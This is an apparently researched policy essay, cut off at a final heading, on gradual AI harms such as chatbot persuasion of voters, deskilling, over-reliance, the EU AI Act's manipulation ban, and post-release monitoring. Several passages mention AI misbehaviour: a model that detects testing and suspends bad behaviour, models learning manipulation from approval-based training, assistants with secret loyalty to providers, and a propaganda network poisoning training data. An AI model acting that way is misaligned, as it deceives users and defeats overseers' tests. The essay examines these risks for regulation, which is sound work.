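Getting people to talk to a chatbot is probably the hardest part of using one to persuade them. The political scientist Ethan Porter told Smithsonian magazine that it would be very hard to get people even to engage with these chatbots outside an experiment. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect fears about AI persuasion to exceed the reality, because most people will keep consuming little political news and lasting changes in public opinion are hard to achieve.

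Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Campaigns and covert influence operations have reportedly begun using AI for text conversations with voters. The method is apparently in use outside the laboratory, but there is no evidence here that it has changed an election result. Researchers could test whether it does by having a campaign offer the chatbot in randomly chosen districts and comparing the votes there with those in other districts.

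Chatbots that inform voters seem to affect them differently from chatbots that argue with them. In a Canadian experiment that Macdonald (2026) describes, a chatbot that explained the parties' positions improved voters' understanding but had little effect on which party they preferred or how they intended to vote. How people set up a chatbot may therefore matter as much as how capable it is.

### Elections and institutions

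Democratic erosion is a decline in the institutions that let people choose and remove their rulers, such as courts, legislatures and a free press. It can happen without any voter changing their mind, as with the newspaper that missed the park vote. An election can also change hands without any damage to democracy, for example if a chatbot wins voters over with accurate arguments and the losing side accepts the result.

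Persuasion experiments are therefore weak evidence about erosion, though they do suggest one way it might happen. If AI became the best means of campaigning available to every party, the companies that supply it could influence politics by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this would concentrate power even if every party had equal access. They also mention that cheap persuasion could instead help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

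AI might strengthen democratic institutions. Citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public study an issue and make recommendations, typically have 50 to 200 members. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI could let thousands take part by translating, summarising contributions and finding points of agreement. They want people to keep making the decisions, and they list flattery and over-reliance among the risks. A summary that left out minority opinions could also do gradual harm, especially if officials stopped reading the original contributions.

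### Do people lose skills when they rely on AI?

Some of the most direct evidence of lost skill comes from a study of doctors. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 60 patients per 1,000.

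The doctors were experienced, so inexperience does not explain the fall. But the study was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed when the AI was introduced. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true fall could be small.

Losing a skill is harmful if the AI may be unavailable, or if people need the skill to check the AI's work. In other cases the loss may not matter. Few people mind, for example, that calculators have made them worse at long division. If a hospital's AI system were always available, the hospital might accept doctors who were worse without it in return for better results with it. But if those doctors also became worse at noticing when the system missed something, the hospital could lose part of that benefit without knowing it.

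Studies of AI tutors show that their effects depend heavily on how people use them. In Sierra Leone, Google DeepMind (June 2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led work with an AI tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. At an American university, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations across 30 instructors, which would move an average student to about the 36th percentile. In Tennessee middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low (August 2026) found that software with an AI tutor produced small gains, similar to those from software without one, and that students seldom used the tutor.

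One explanation is that teachers in Sierra Leone made sure students did the thinking, while some university students let the tutor do it for them. That would fit with over-reliance. But the trials also differed in the students' ages, the subjects and how the researchers measured learning, so comparing them cannot show whether this explanation is right. A trial that gave the same students the same tutor, with and without a teacher in charge, would be a better test.

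### Do people give up their own judgement?

Relying on AI for personal decisions is harder to measure, because there is no exam for it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, January 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might be distorting users' beliefs, replacing their values or leading them to act against those values. One sign would be a user asking for the exact words of a message to a partner and sending it unchanged.

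The researchers found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, with higher rates on personal topics such as relationships. Such cases are rare for any one user, but if people had 100 million conversations with an AI system in a day, a rate of one in 2,000 would mean 50,000 severe cases. The researchers measured the potential for harm that was visible in transcripts, and could not usually see what people did afterwards. Some users may have later decided to ignore the advice.

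Users tended to rate the more worrying conversations more favourably than others. Developers use people's approval to train their models, so if users reward an assistant for making decisions for them, training could make it do so more often. That would be an unintended feedback loop of the kind that Li and colleagues fear.

In one longer experiment, three weeks of repeated interaction with a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions. Another experiment randomly assigned people to different types of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. The assignments had no significant effect on the outcomes measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did tend to fare worse, but their heavier use may have been a result of their problems. For example, someone who has just lost a partner may be lonelier and also talk to a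 chatbot more.

There is also evidence of benefit. Li and colleagues mention week-long studies in which people felt less lonely just after using an AI companion. Studies that short cannot show whether someone who feels better after every conversation might still end the year with fewer friends.

### Effects over years and across whole societies

Theories of accumulating harm describe changes over years or decades, but most of the experiments lasted minutes or weeks. Even the ten-month follow-up on persuasion measured the remaining effect of a few conversations, not the effect of talking to an AI every day. Longer studies are difficult because developers replace their models every few months. By the end of a five-year trial, participants would have used many different systems, and the results might not apply to the next one.

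Researchers could learn more from short studies by measuring recovery as well as loss. The Polish centres, for example, could ask some doctors to work without AI for three months and see whether their detection rates returned to their earlier level. A quick recovery would suggest that regular practice is enough to prevent lasting damage. If the rates did not recover, each year of reliance would be harder to reverse.

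Effects on a whole society are even harder to isolate. An experiment compares people who use AI with people who don't, but both groups read the same newspapers and live under the same government. If AI weakened local journalism, both groups would be equally badly informed, and the experiment would show no difference. Researchers could compare regions that adopted AI at different times, as economists often do with new laws. But regions that adopted early may already have been richer or better educated, and people everywhere use the same few chatbots.

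Several harms might also interact. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that in complex systems minor failures can combine into a catastrophe even when each part seems to work as intended. Separate studies of tutors, doctors and voters could all find small effects and miss how those effects interact. But the small effects might never combine, and a theory that predicts disaster at an unspecified time is very hard to refute.

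It is just as uncertain how far people will adapt. The coached debaters did not catch up with the AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But people can protect themselves without winning the argument, for example by closing the chat window, and teachers can set more work in class. Jedlička cites psychological evidence that people often push back when they feel someone is restricting their freedom.

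Adaptation can have costs of its own. A voter who has caught a chatbot inventing statistics may stop believing the correct ones too.

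## Can a gradual harm be given a legal or technical limit?

Suppose 10 million people talk to a chatbot before an election, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of changing their vote because of it. The chatbot would change about 50,000 votes. If those votes all moved from one leading candidate to the other, the gap would change by 100,000, which could decide a close national election. Yet no user would have suffered an injury that a court would recognise.

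Even a voter who switched could not show that the chatbot was responsible. Suppose the chatbot changed the minds of 50,000 users, and another 400,000 would have switched anyway because of a debate or a scandal. The chance that it caused any one voter's switch is then about 11%. In most civil cases, a claimant has to show that the defendant probably caused the harm, and 11% is far too low for that.

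Researchers could detect the effect only by comparing large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need to give the chatbot to about 25,000 randomly chosen people, withhold it from another 25,000 and ask both groups how they had voted. A company with 10 million users could do this fairly easily, but a regulator would need the company's help.

### The EU ban on manipulation

The main attempt to prohibit this kind of harm is Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* list four conditions, all of which must hold:

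- Somebody sells, deploys or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

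There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. Because breaches of Article 5 carry the highest fines in the Act, the Commission wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly.

Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, for example by flashing an image too quickly for viewers to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques, such as background sound that makes users anxious, exploit people's biases or vulnerabilities. They count as manipulative even if people notice them but cannot resist. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to run a scam.

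The word "purposefully" is misleading, because no human has to intend the manipulation. The Commission explains that a model might learn to manipulate from examples in its training data, or because people rated manipulative answers more highly during training. This helps the ban cover gradual harms, which often have no culprit. But the ban does not apply if the manipulation is incidental and the company has taken appropriate precautions. A chatbot's accidental falsehoods may also be exempt, particularly if the company has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as elections.

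The Commission also gives the example of an AI system that recognises when someone is testing it and suspends its bad behaviour until the test is over. The ban may cover such a system if it is likely to cause significant harm. The same provision could therefore apply both to a scam and to the kind of deception that IDAIS wanted to prohibit as a threat to human control.

The chatbot in the voting example might not use any of these techniques. In the persuasion experiments, models changed the most minds by supplying many facts, most of them accurate. EU courts have held that accurate information can still mislead consumers if its presentation distorts their decisions, so a one-sided selection of true facts might count as deceptive. A regulator would then have to explain how that selection differed from an ordinary campaign speech.

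### Small distortions and significant harm

The distortion must go beyond minor influence and lawful persuasion. Regulators normally ask how a technique would affect the average person in the group it targets, but they can consider particular individuals if the messages are highly personalised. They do not have to wait for the full effects to appear.

In the voting example, the average user has a 99.5% chance of voting as they would have anyway, so it would be hard to argue that the chatbot had appreciably impaired that person's judgement. The ban also covers distortion of a group's behaviour, but the test is about the group's average member, so it is unclear whether many slight effects could add up to an appreciable one.

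The requirement of significant harm is an even bigger obstacle. The Act's explanation of the ban, on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, mentions damage to physical or psychological health and to financial interests, and a changed vote is none of these. The list begins with "in particular", so other kinds of harm could count, but a court would have to decide that they do.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the factors that decide whether harm is significant include cumulative effects, scale, duration and reversibility, which all seem to suit gradual harms. However, the effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case. The Forum notes that political targeting, for example, could significantly affect citizens without causing them significant harm.

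The ban also mostly doesn't cover over-reliance. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission's examples of systems unlikely to cause significant harm include AI companions designed to increase user engagement, provided they do not manipulate or deceive. Someone who gradually gave up their friends for a companion openly designed to be good company might therefore have no case.

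| Condition | Cloned voice of a relative asks for money | Chatbot changes 1 vote in 200 with mostly accurate claims | User comes to depend on a companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Deceptive | Possibly none | Depends on the design |
| Distortion | The victim pays a stranger | Slight for the average user | Hard to separate from free choice |
| Significant harm | Lost savings | No recognised injury to any voter | Possible, but slow and hard to trace to the app |

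### Why the ban is so narrow

Boine's doctoral thesis in law, *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (2025), argues that the ban misses much manipulation because EU lawmakers assumed people decide rationally unless something bypasses their reason. Decisions mix reasoning with emotion, habit and bias. Counting any added non-rational influence as manipulation would cover nearly all advertising. Boine thinks the EU's definition is too close to the opposite extreme, which counts only influence that bypasses reason altogether and so covers very little.

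A draft of the Act that leaked in April 2021 was much broader. It would have prohibited AI that manipulates people's behaviour, opinions or decisions through the layout of choices or other parts of an interface, to their detriment, even if the detriment was not significant. It would also have banned using predictions about people to target their vulnerabilities. The Commission removed both provisions before publishing its formal proposal about a week later. The Commission also considered banning harmful micro-targeting of voters, but decided that laws on data protection, consumer rights and online platforms would deal with the problem.

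The 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament's amendments later added manipulative and deceptive ones. The final Act also covers effects that nobody intended. Boine's complaint about an excessive focus on subliminal techniques therefore applies more to the proposal than to the final Act. But the requirement of significant harm remains, and a separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only those due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. If a chatbot exploited someone's recent bereavement, a regulator would have to rely on the general manipulation ban and prove all its conditions.

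A broader ban would have had drawbacks. It could have covered a shopping site that lists its most profitable product first, since that layout influences customers, often slightly to their detriment. Companies facing the Act's highest fines might have removed useful recommendations along with manipulative ones.

### Limits on design and data

Other EU laws restrict particular methods of influence without requiring proof of significant harm. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. Such designs include pop-ups that keep asking about a choice the user has already made, and subscriptions that are harder to cancel than to start, which an inspector can check by counting clicks. But Article 25 covers only online platforms, and Boine points out that other systems also use AI to influence people.

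Under the EU's rules on political advertising, a campaign may target people online only with personal data that they provided themselves and separately agreed to let it use for political advertising. The rules also ban profiling people by characteristics such as religion or political opinion. In April 2022, the French presidential candidate Éric Zemmour texted thousands of people a link to an appeal to Jewish voters. He argued that his party's data broker had listed people interested in antisemitism, not Jewish people. Boine expects the new rules to close this loophole, although the passage that deals with it is not binding.

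Investigators can check a consent form or a targeting list without having to find out whether anyone changed their vote. But the forbidden method may not be what causes the harm. Personalisation added very little to persuasion in the experiments, so a ban on targeting might make no difference to most of the 50,000 votes.

Repetition could matter more. Boine describes how a campaign can reach someone through several apps and websites, so that one sponsor's message seems to come from many independent sources. In the 2016 US presidential election, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica targeted the same voters through at least four apps and websites. A platform that checked only its own advertisements would have seen only a fraction of what each voter received.

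The AI Act's manipulation ban also creates a design duty. If a general-purpose chatbot could manipulate people and cause significant harm, the Commission expects its provider to take proportionate measures before release, such as technical safeguards, restrictions on use and user controls. For a companion app, this might mean letting users end a conversation without showing them messages urging them to stay. The duty is easier to enforce if regulators name specific features, since companies can argue for years about what is "appropriate".

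### Company thresholds for persuasion

AI companies could instead limit how persuasive their models become. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capability thresholds in its safety framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm would be likely to result. This threshold suits gradual influence better than many safety tests do, because it covers effects that develop over a series of interactions. But "substantially" and "severe" are not defined numerically, and a model that crosses the threshold requires safeguards rather than a halt.

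The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists large-scale manipulation as one of four high-risk domains, alongside weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*). The code describes the risk as a strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour that targets large populations or important decision-makers. Companies that sign the code must assess this risk, but each sets its own risk levels, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about equally persuasive models.

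Under its original framework, from 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four main risks, and the highest level was a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In April 2025, the company stopped tracking persuasion because it did not meet the framework's revised criteria. These required a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

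This reasoning has some merit, since a persuasive model does not directly kill thousands of people, and a restriction on campaigning addresses a likely misuse more precisely than a general limit on persuasive ability would. But requiring harm to be immediate or irremediable excludes most gradual harms by definition, however large they become. The restriction on campaigning also does not cover an assistant that influences people's politics without a campaign's involvement. OpenAI signed the EU code in 2025, so it has to assess harmful manipulation in Europe anyway.

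### Why thresholds suit weapons better than elections

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 experts in AI safety, infrastructure, democracy, weapons and discrimination. One of the 27 measures they asked about was a red line set by a third party, with an immediate halt if a model crossed it. Depending on the type of risk, 51% to 78% of the experts agreed this would be effective. In their comments, experts thought thresholds would be especially helpful for weapons and infrastructure, but several said thresholds would be hard to define for bias or effects on democratic processes.

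The researchers told the experts to assume that a competent regulator would enforce every measure, so the experts' doubts were not only about whether governments would act. The researchers invited 303 people, and industry was underrepresented among the participants.

One reason for the difference is that a test for weapons capability can measure most of what matters about a model. A model that gives one user the missing step in making a pathogen may be enough for a disaster. But the effect of a persuasive model also depends on how many people use it, whether it pushes them in the same direction and what rival campaigns do. A chatbot that moves 50,000 votes among 10 million users would move 50 among 10,000. A laboratory test would give the same result in both cases, so a threshold on capability alone cannot distinguish between them.

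A limit could apply to the service instead, requiring a company to do more testing as its audience grew. Some of the experts suggested comparing versions of models already in use, as social media companies do with their recommendation systems. The Future Society reports that participants at the Athens Roundtable also proposed uplift studies of manipulation, with an extra comparison in which AI works alone. These studies would test whether a model could manipulate people, but finding out whether it was doing so on a large scale would require data from the released service.

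### How much proof should a regulator need?

The Athens participants also disagreed about evidence. There was no settled definition of "material" manipulation, and causes were hard to prove. Several participants argued that if governments waited for the "quantifiable evidence" the industry demanded, they might never address systemic harms.

The arithmetic of the voting example supports them. Suppose a regulator tested the chatbot on 2,000 people, compared them with 2,000 others and measured exactly the true effect of half a percentage point. The 95% range would run from about −0.75 to 1.75 points. The company could truthfully say that the study found no significant effect, even though the results would also be compatible with 175,000 changed votes.

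Companies have good reason to ask for numerical limits. Without them, a government could call any chatbot manipulative because ministers disliked its answers. Gradual harms are also easy to imagine, and some feared effects will turn out to be small. A ban on a popular service should therefore require better evidence than suspicion.

A regulator could ask for different amounts of evidence for different actions. It could require monitoring if a product has many users and there is a plausible way for it to cause harm. Signs of a small effect would justify a larger experiment or a design change, and only strong evidence would justify withdrawing the product. The company should have to pay for the larger experiment, since it has the data and would otherwise benefit from leaving the question open.

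### Monitoring after release

A test before release cannot detect a harm that takes months to develop. The Athens participants therefore recommended compulsory monitoring of AI systems with many users, including regular "health checks" by outsiders.

Most reporting rules are poorly suited to gradual harms because they deal with separate incidents. Gomez and colleagues tested an eight-part system for deciding which AI incidents need an international response on ten cases. The system worked well for sudden, severe events with an identifiable cause, but less well for harms that accumulated. In one case, thousands of unconnected people used the chatbot Grok to create sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The researchers considered each image moderately serious, but thought millions of them amounted to a severe harm.

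They added a trigger for patterns, under which incidents that share a root cause and occur within a set period are assessed together. A European law on the digital resilience of financial firms already requires something similar. Suppose a regulator requires a report once 100 users have suffered a certain kind of breakdown, and three companies each know of 40. None has to report, although there are 120 cases in total. If all three trained their chatbots in the same way, the regulator has missed a common cause.

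To find it, the regulator would need the companies to report the type of harm, its date, its severity and its suspected cause in the same format. It would also need a way to avoid counting someone twice if they used two chatbots. The companies hold most of this information and have little reason to volunteer it. Gomez and colleagues see this as an argument for compulsory reporting.

Shared company data would still miss some patterns. A network of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence published propaganda so that AI models would absorb it in training. The monitoring group NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots and found that the chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. Investigators uncovered the wider set of Russian operations through intelligence work, journalism and independent tests, not through AI companies' records.

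Different kinds of harm are also difficult to add up. Going by the severity scale's written descriptions, the Grok images and the psychological harm from chatbots both reached level 3 out of 5 in several categories, but neither reached level 4 in any. Gomez and colleagues still concluded that both cases needed escalation. Their judgement seems reasonable, but a company could challenge it because the scale has no rule for combining distress, dependence and loss of dignity.

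### Triggers for harms that never stop

Some harms have no beginning or end to report. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT did not necessarily cause these signs, since some people in any large population have them. A rule that required an emergency response to any such harm would always be in force, but ignoring such harms would leave these users out.

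Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud but investigate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Companies would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and report any sharp or sustained rise. So far, OpenAI has measured signs of mental illness and Anthropic has measured disempowerment. These categories overlap but are not the same, and both companies have published occasional studies rather than a continuous record.

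The method depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose severe cases start at 5 per 10,000 conversations and rise by 5% a month. An alarm triggered by a 20% rise in a single month would never sound, even though the rate would reach 16 per 10,000 after two years. If the company compared each month with the original rate instead, the alarm would sound in the fourth month. Even then, a rate that was high from the start and stayed constant would never trigger it, so a regulator would also need a maximum that did not depend on past rates.

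Monitoring has its own dangers, because the relevant conversations are often among the most private. Companies could report totals without names, but a person or program would still have to classify what people wrote. A government might also be tempted to use a system for detecting political manipulation to find out who holds which opinions.

### Caps on cumulative exposure

Radiation protection sets stricter limits on small harms that add up. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that workers receive no more than 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years, and no more than 50 in any single year. Regulators assume every extra dose adds a little to the risk of cancer, so they cap the total even though nobody can say which dose would cause a tumour. Employers must also keep doses as far below the cap as reasonably achievable.

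A similar cap could work for AI if harm depended on how often people were exposed. Suppose each conversation with a persuasive chatbot shifts someone's opinion by 2 points, and half of any remaining shift wears off each week. If these shifts add up, daily conversations would eventually move the person by about 21 points, and weekly ones by 4. A limit of one conversation a week would prevent most of the effect without banning any particular conversation.

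But exposure to AI has no common unit like the one used for radiation. An hour of practising Spanish with a chatbot does not carry the same risk as an hour in which it agrees with a user that their sister is plotting against them. A nuclear worker's dose record can also be passed to a new employer, whereas a cap on someone's total use of AI would require companies to share records of who talks to which chatbot.

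Radiation caps do not apply to patients, because they benefit directly from their scans and treatment. Doctors have to justify each exposure instead. A fixed limit on chatbot use could similarly do more harm than good to people who rely on chatbots because of a disability. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, takes a milder approach for children by requiring operators to remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours.

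Limiting the persuader would be more practical than limiting the user. Many countries already cap candidates' spending without measuring how each advertisement affects voters. A country could similarly cap the number of conversations a campaign's chatbot may have. Suppose each conversation had a 1 in 200 chance of changing a vote. A cap of 200,000 conversations would then keep the expected number of changed votes to about 1,000. An auditor could check the number of conversations from the supplier's records without learning what any voter had said. The cap would not stop covert foreign operations or a general-purpose assistant with a political slant, and in the United States it would probably be challenged on free speech grounds.

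### What can be banned, and what can only be reduced

Some parts of a gradual harm are specific acts that a government can forbid even if no one can measure the total damage, while others are side effects of things people are entitled to do.

| Part of the harm | Suitable limit | What a regulator would check |
|---|---|---|
| AI that pretends to be human | Ban | Test conversations |
| AI that secretly serves its provider against the user | Ban | Internal instructions and comparison tests |
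| Interfaces that obstruct a user's choice | Ban on listed features | The interface itself |
| Open persuasion of many people | Monitoring, and caps for campaigns | Experiments and numbers of conversations |
| Over-reliance | Monitoring and changes in design | Usage data and tests of people's skills |
| Weaker public institutions | Measurement and public support | Trends across society |

Undisclosed impersonation is the easiest to ban. The AI Act already requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to AI. A tester can ask a chatbot thousands of times whether it is human and count how often it says yes. But a ban would not prevent most AI persuasion, because chatbots also changed the opinions of voters who knew they were talking to AI. It is still worthwhile because it protects people from one kind of deception.

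A ban on secret loyalty would address a more serious abuse, in which an AI system serves its provider or deployer while appearing to serve the user. The Athens participants saw this as a key feature of unacceptable persuasion. For example, a bank's assistant might have hidden instructions to steer customers towards the bank's own mortgages. The offence would be the hidden instruction, so a regulator could prove it from company documents or a whistleblower's evidence without finding a customer who had lost money.

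Testers could also check for covert loyalty by asking the assistant to compare two mortgages, then swapping the banks' names and asking again. If its advice followed the name rather than the terms of the loan, the assistant would be biased. That alone would not prove a secret instruction, because the model might have picked up the preference from its training data. A regulator could require the bank to correct an accidental bias and reserve the penalty for a deliberate one.

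Open persuasion and over-reliance are harder to forbid because they closely resemble things people value. Voters are entitled to hear arguments, and a doctor may be right to trust software that finds more tumours. Governments can still act on monitoring results. For example, if doctors' detection rates without AI fell below a set level, a hospital could schedule regular sessions without it until the rates recovered.

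Sometimes a gradual harm has no culprit to restrain. If a newspaper stops sending a reporter to council meetings, for example, neither the newspaper nor the company that supplies its software has broken a rule. The town could still decide that a journalist should attend at least half of the council's meetings, and pay for independent coverage whenever attendance fell below that.

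## Do red lines for extreme risks help or hinder action on gradual harms?

Suppose a parliament has time to pass only one AI bill before an election. One draft would forbid companies to release models that help people make biological weapons. Another would require them to measure how much users depend on their chatbots. If bills like the first always take priority, a campaign for red lines could hinder action on gradual harms, even if no campaigner opposes the second bill. But the weapons bill might create a regulator that later addresses over-reliance on chatbots.

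### Four positions

Some critics think extreme scenarios draw attention, money and law away from harm that is already happening. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that more urgent harms should come first, especially as researchers have fewer resources. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that when people debate whether a future system might escape human control, they stop asking who owns the data and who profits. It adds that if only specialists can understand the threat, industry insiders gain authority at the expense of voters.

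Supporters of a short list of red lines think that only an irreversible disaster justifies a ban. If a harm builds up slowly, governments may have time to notice it and try something milder. ICT4Peace's proposal for a small binding treaty comes close to this view, and the IDAIS list of 2024 is limited to weapons, hacking and loss of control. A longer list gives each government more reasons to refuse. It could also weaken the other prohibitions. If a "red line" against addictive companion apps had exceptions, people might expect exceptions to the one against AI-designed pathogens.

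Others think red lines for extreme risks and action on gradual harms belong together. Rotenberg (2026), who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, writes that some harms are "systemic and irreversible once entrenched". His prohibitions would include social scoring and mass biometric surveillance in public spaces. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) argues that red lines merely apply existing human rights law to AI. On this view, gradual harms also endanger the limits on extreme risks, because those limits depend on courts, regulators and the public's trust in what it is told.

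*Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) lists catastrophic weapons risks alongside surveillance, misinformation and a breakdown in trust. The declaration comes from The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures. Its signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, known for warning about loss of control, and Kate Crawford and Alondra Nelson, better known for work on AI's social effects.

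Some people think both programmes overreach. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) criticised policy based on "speculative risks" and also dismissed concern with climate or equity as ideological. He wants governments to update existing rules for particular uses and industries. For example, medical regulators would deal with AI in hospitals, and patients injured by it could sue. The R Street Institute (2023), an American think tank, is sceptical of AI treaties and prefers non-binding norms.

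The American government has not followed this approach consistently. It has restricted or delayed the release of some of the most advanced models on national security grounds, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026).

This disagreement is partly about values and partly about three factual questions: whether attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other, whether the same institutions can deal with both, and whether a longer list of red lines makes agreement harder.

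### Do frightening headlines crowd out other worries?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the effect on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

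Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, depending on their group. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The third experiment included all three questions.

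The headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third experiment was not significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. Participants in the third experiment also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

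One result suggests distraction, but the third experiment did not replicate it. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered ratings of the *impact* of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after the correction. The third experiment found a rise of 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.4 based on its p-value, which is hard to reconcile with a true fall of 0.42.

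Five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage. The main questions also mentioned the immediate harms, which a distracted person might never think of unprompted. And even a minister who worries equally about two problems can schedule a debate on only one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators.

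Campaigners against extreme risks may need public concern about other harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not kept people mobilised, and that people become more concerned when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Where do lawmakers spend their time?

The subjects of American states' AI laws are a rough measure of the states' priorities. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 such laws enacted in 2025. Of these, 67 dealt with deepfakes and only two, in California and New York, with the safety of the most powerful models. Brennen counts another 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, including 14 on companion chatbots or similar products. By then, Illinois was the only other state whose legislators had passed a comparable safety bill, although Connecticut had protected whistleblowers at companies that build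 the most powerful models.

Extreme risks clearly do not dominate state legislation. But deepfake laws mostly address specific acts with specific victims, so they are not laws on gradual harm either. The companion chatbot laws come closer, though they commonly require warnings that the chatbot is not human and measures on self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Legislators seem to be passing over gradual harms mainly in favor of more visible present harms.

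California and New York, the two states that passed safety laws for the most powerful AI models in 2025, also passed that year's two laws on companion chatbots. If the subjects competed strongly for legislators' time, a state that took up one would be less likely to take up the other. But legislatures with the expertise and will to pass AI laws may do more of both, even if the subjects do compete.

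Federal documents show a similar pattern. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to classify 684 enacted and proposed documents from January 2020 to January 2026. The table shows how many mention each risk and how many of those describe measures against it in detail.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | With detailed measures |
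|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 130 | 50 |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Over-reliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 |
| Loss of human agency | 64 | 16 |
| Loss of a shared view of reality | 41 | 12 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

Federal officials and legislators have paid about as much attention to disinformation as to weapons. They have mentioned over-reliance in few documents, and AI that pursues its own goals, a central fear of people who warn about extinction, in even fewer. Hung and colleagues find that the gaps tend to be where harms are complex, "indirect or cumulative", or where nobody is clearly responsible. That description fits most gradual harms and some extreme ones. The count leaves out general laws, such as those on competition, so the government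 may be doing more about concentrated power than the table shows.

According to *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), African governments' AI strategies and public statements give little attention to either gradual harms such as democratic erosion or the extreme risks of the most capable systems. Each kind of risk may lose more attention to AI's promised benefits than to the other. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed the reports of 18 American state AI committees and found that they consistently emphasised benefits over risks, which they tended to discuss only briefly.

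International summits offer more support for the distraction argument. Existential risk dominated the agenda of Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. According to AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, US Vice President Kamala Harris used a speech on the sidelines to insist that threats "currently causing harm" also demanded action. The focus on existential risk did not last. Kratsios noted with approval that later summits had moved from safety to "action" and then to "impact", and the UN dialogue in July 2026 covered access and human rights as well as safety.

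### What about money?

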